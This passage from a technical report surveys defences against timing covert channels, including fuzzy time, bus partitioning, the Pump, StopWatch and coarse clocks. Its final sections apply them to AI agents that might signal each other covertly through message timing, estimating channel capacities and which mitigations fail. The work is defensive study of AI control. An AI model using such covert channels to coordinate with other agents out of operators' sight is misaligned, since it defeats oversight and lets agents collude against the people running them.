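3. It holds the program's outputs in the same way, using a separate series of random ticks.
4. It updates the time that programs can read only at a tick, and rounds it to the nearest tenth of a second.

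The receiving program now gets about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Distinguishing more levels of bus traffic could make up for only a little of this loss, because doubling the number of levels adds one bit to each reading. Each processor also has its own random ticks, so the sender can't tell when the receiver takes a reading.

In benchmarks that ran several programs at once, fuzzy time used 5 to 6% of the processor's capacity. Gray points out that this figure covers throughput, not response time. A disk request waits for one tick on the way out, and the reply waits for another on the way back. If each wait averages 10 milliseconds, a database that makes 1,000 requests one after another takes 20 seconds longer. The method also needs more than 1,400 random bits per second, and the kernel's designers accepted lower-quality random numbers to generate them fast enough. Programs that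 need accurate time, such as real-time controllers, may be unable to run under fuzzy time.

### Reducing a channel and closing it

Hu reported that the bus channel carried less than ten bits per second under fuzzy time. When Gray asked about this figure, Hu and Wray said their team had written a pair of programs to use the channel and timed them on the real system. A test like this shows that the channel can carry at least the measured rate, but it doesn't rule out that better programs could send more.

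Trostle (1993) mathematically modeled a fuzzy-time operating system and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, with the same 20-millisecond average between ticks. One proposed remedy was to redesign the scheduler, which decides which program runs next. This suggests that the channel ran through scheduling rather than the bus, so the two figures may both be right. But Trostle's estimate means that ten bits per second was not a safe limit for the whole system.

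Such a reduction protects large documents better than short secrets. A one-megabyte document takes 2.2 hours to leak at 1,000 bits per second and almost two days at 50 bits per second. A 128-bit encryption key leaks in less than three seconds even at the lower rate. The pump's code from the cellar would still work, because ticks a few hundredths of a second apart hardly change gaps of two and four seconds.

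Gray proposed a different defence, called probabilistic partitioning, that can close the bus channel completely. Every 10 milliseconds, a random number generator chooses one of two modes for the whole bus. In the open mode, the processors compete for the bus as usual. In the partitioned mode, each processor gets a fixed share of bus time whether or not it needs it, so no processor can slow down another.

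The designer chooses the fraction $r$ of the time that the bus is open. If the receiver can distinguish 100 levels of traffic, Gray's model gives a capacity of about $664\,r$ bits per second. The next table applies the model to a machine with four processors, each of which can use the whole bus in open mode if the others are idle.

| Share of time the bus is open | Channel capacity (bits per second) | Most of the bus one processor can use |
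|---|---|---|
| 100% | 664 | 100% |
| 50% | about 330 | 62.5% |
| 10% | about 66 | 32.5% |
| 1% | about 7 | 25.8% |
| 0% | 0 | 25% |

Most of the performance loss comes from the first large reductions in the channel's capacity. Once a designer has cut the channel to 7 bits per second, closing it completely lowers bus performance by less than one more percentage point. Gray calls this measure of performance simplistic because it ignores how often a processor needs more than its share, and he did not test the design on real hardware. The design also requires special hardware and affects only the bus, whereas fuzzy time weakens every timing channel in the system.

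### The Pump

A designer can also disturb the signal instead of the receiver's clock. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) considers a low-security system that sends messages to a high-security one. Information is supposed to flow only from the low system to the high one. But the low system needs acknowledgements to know that its messages arrived, and the high system can convey information through their timing. Removing the acknowledgements would close this channel, but the low system could not then detect a lost message or a crashed receiver.

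The Pump is a trusted device with a buffer, placed between a low system and a high system. It stores and acknowledges each message from the low system, and the high system collects the message later. This separates the two systems' timing as long as the buffer has room. When the buffer is full, the Pump can accept a new message only after the high system removes an old one, so the low system can again observe the high system's timing.

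To keep the buffer from filling, the Pump delays its acknowledgements by random amounts. It adjusts the average so that

$$\bar{L} \approx \bar{H}_m,$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average time the low system waits for an acknowledgement, and $\bar{H}_m$ is the average time the high system took to respond to the last $m$ messages. If the high system has been taking 200 milliseconds per message, acknowledgements also take 200 milliseconds on average, but each one varies at random. The random part follows an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. With a maximum, the low system would know that any longer delay came from the high system.

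The high system can still influence the average, but one response changes it by only $1/m$ of the difference. Kang and Moskowitz compare the maximum capacity with that of an ordinary protocol:

$$C_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1}{O}, \qquad C_{\text{Pump}} < \frac{1}{nO}.$$

Here $O$ is the minimum time an acknowledgement takes, $n$ is the number of messages the buffer can hold, and $m$ is at least $n$. If $O$ is one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. Kang and Moskowitz do not fully prove the second formula. They say a complete analysis of signals sent through the moving average would be complicated, and they rely partly on their judgement that the limit still holds.

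The Pump adds almost no delay in normal use, because even without it the low system couldn't keep sending messages faster than the high system accepts them. The main drawback is that it adds a device both systems must trust.

### StopWatch

Cloud computing revived interest in these defences because unrelated customers run virtual machines on the same hardware. In *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (2011), Vattikonda, Das and Shacham revisited fuzzy time and considered removing precise timers from Xen, a widely used program for running virtual machines.

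StopWatch, the system that ties a virtual machine's clock to the number of instructions it has executed, also changes the timing of other events to stop a customer's virtual machine from learning about a neighbour by timing network packets and disk operations (Li, Gao and Reiter, 2013, *Mitigating Access-Driven Timing Channels in Clouds using StopWatch*). It runs three identical copies of each virtual machine on different computers, arranged so that no neighbour shares a computer with more than one copy. When a packet arrives, each computer proposes a delivery time, and all three copies receive the packet at the median of these times.

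Suppose the three copies propose 103, 104 and 140 milliseconds, and the last proposal is late because that copy has a busy neighbour. All three copies receive the packet at the median, 104 milliseconds. If the neighbour had been idle and the last proposal had been 103.5, they would have received it at 103.5. The neighbour can move the delivery time only between 103 and 104 milliseconds. If StopWatch used the average instead, the busy neighbour would delay the packet by about 12 milliseconds.

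A gateway forwards each outgoing packet when the second of its three copies arrives, so the packet leaves at the median of the three arrival times.

The median protects well only if the other two copies keep similar time. If those copies proposed 103 and 160 milliseconds, the neighbour could move the result by up to 57 milliseconds. Li and colleagues therefore require the cloud operator to give every copy enough resources to run at a similar speed.

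Even then, some information remains. In an example where a neighbour doubled the average time between events, an observer could detect the neighbour with high confidence from one observation without StopWatch, but needed nearly a hundred with it. Li and colleagues prefer medians to random delays because a designer who adds random delays has to guess what the timing would be without the neighbour, while the other two copies show it directly.

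This protection slows programs down. Under StopWatch, network-heavy programs took up to 2.8 times as long, and computing tasks took up to 2.3 times as long. An earlier prototype downloaded files about ten times more slowly than an ordinary server, mostly because every incoming acknowledgement had to wait for the computers to agree on a time. Running three copies of each virtual machine also reduces how many a cloud can hold. A cloud of 21 computers, each with room for ten virtual machines, can normally run 210, but with StopWatch it can run at most 70. That is still far more than the 21 it could run if each customer had a separate computer.

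*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* describes a later system that also changes both clocks, giving programs a deterministic internal time and pacing their inputs and outputs to limit what an outside observer can learn.

### Coarser clocks

A simpler defence is to make the clock coarser and change nothing else. All the major web browsers did this after the first timing attacks on them, according to *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks* by Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues. The paper proves that a coarser clock can sometimes leak more than a finer one, but not in a deterministic system if the coarser clock's tick is a whole multiple of the finer clock's.

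Where a clock's ticks fall matters as well as how far apart they are. A clock that ticks every two seconds gives the same reading for events at 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, but one that ticks every three seconds gives different readings. A designer therefore has to analyse each system separately, and can't assume that a setting that worked in one will work in another.

### Applying the same methods to agents

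The estimates below are inferred from this older work and simple calculations, not from tests on agents. Suppose the agents exchange messages through a message broker, a program that receives each message and decides when to deliver it. One agent sends the pump's pulses, and another reads them.

#### Timestamps

An operator who leaves timestamps out of a model's prompt removes most of what the model could use to measure the time between events. This is easier than taking the clock away from an ordinary program. But the operator also has to consider tool results, file dates and any command line that returns the time, just as the VAX kernel had to intercept every event that could serve as a clock.

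Rounding the timestamps is a milder option. If they show only the minute, two pulses usually have the same timestamp whether they are two or four seconds apart, so the agent can't tell the gaps apart.

#### Batched delivery

The broker can also hold all messages and deliver them once a minute. A message then waits 30 seconds on average, and the time gaps between messages in a batch disappear. Their order can still carry information, so if the agents' work doesn't depend on it, the broker can sort each batch by a rule unrelated to arrival times.

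The number of messages in each batch also carries information. If a batch holds up to 15 identical messages, the count has 16 possible values, so it can carry at most four bits per minute. Delivering the same number of messages every minute, with blank ones to make up the total, would remove this information. Like Gray's partitioned bus, it would reserve capacity that often goes unused.

#### Random release times

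If the broker instead delays each message separately by a random time of up to a minute, the average wait is again 30 seconds. Two pulses that leave two seconds apart then arrive in the wrong order 47% of the time, almost as often as if their order were random. This makes the pump's code unreadable, but it could also disrupt ordinary work, for example if a correction arrives before the message it corrects. The broker could keep the messages in order, but then their order would still carry information.

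The operator has to choose the size of the delays to suit a particular timescale. Delays of up to a minute hide timing differences of a few seconds but not of several hours. Larger delays would hide more, but they would also slow every legitimate message.

#### Separate schedules

With event-driven invocation, an arriving message can trigger the receiving agent immediately, so the sender partly controls when the receiver runs. An operator can prevent this by calling each agent on its own schedule. If the broker delivers each batch to every agent at exactly the same time, the agents can also use the batches as a shared count, like an orchestrator's rounds. Separate random schedules would make this count less useful, much as separate random ticks did in the VAX kernel.

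Calling an agent every ten minutes means 144 calls a day even when there is nothing to do, and an urgent message may have to wait almost ten minutes.

#### Medians

StopWatch's method seems less suitable for agents that deliberately time their own messages. It uses the median timing of three copies, which hides a neighbour's effect on one of them. If the sending agent waits four seconds, all three copies do too, so the median is also four seconds. StopWatch also relies on the copies producing identical output, but copies of a language-model agent often word their replies differently.

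### What agents and operators lose

The time information that supports a signal is also useful for ordinary work, such as judging whether a share price is out of date. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested used timestamps so poorly that removing them would have made fairly little difference to the models' work. But models can improve with training, and the more skilfully agents use the time, the more their work suffers when an operator takes it away.

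Operators can limit the harm that rounded times do to an agent's work by matching the rounding to the task. An agent that checks hotel availability can probably manage with times rounded to the nearest ten minutes, but one that trades shares can't. If the same agent does both jobs, the operator has to give it a precise clock, accept poor decisions about shares, or assign the jobs to separate agents.

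Deadlines are easier to handle because the model doesn't need to track time itself. The surrounding software can keep an accurate clock, refuse late actions, and tell the agent only that its time has run out. This works for fixed deadlines, but an agent that has to plan how to use its remaining time needs at least a rough estimate of it. Accurate deadlines are also of little use if messages arrive late. If messages are delivered once a minute, a request that expires in 30 seconds may expire before the agent receives it.

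Operators also need precise times to investigate failures, find slow services and check whether messages follow an unexplained pattern, but they can keep these times hidden from the agents. The VAX kernel similarly kept the time to the nearest millisecond for its own use but gave it to programs only in tenths of a second. A message broker could record exactly when each message arrived and was delivered, in a log that the agents' tools can't open. If an agent has to read logs for its job, the operator can give it a copy with rounded times.
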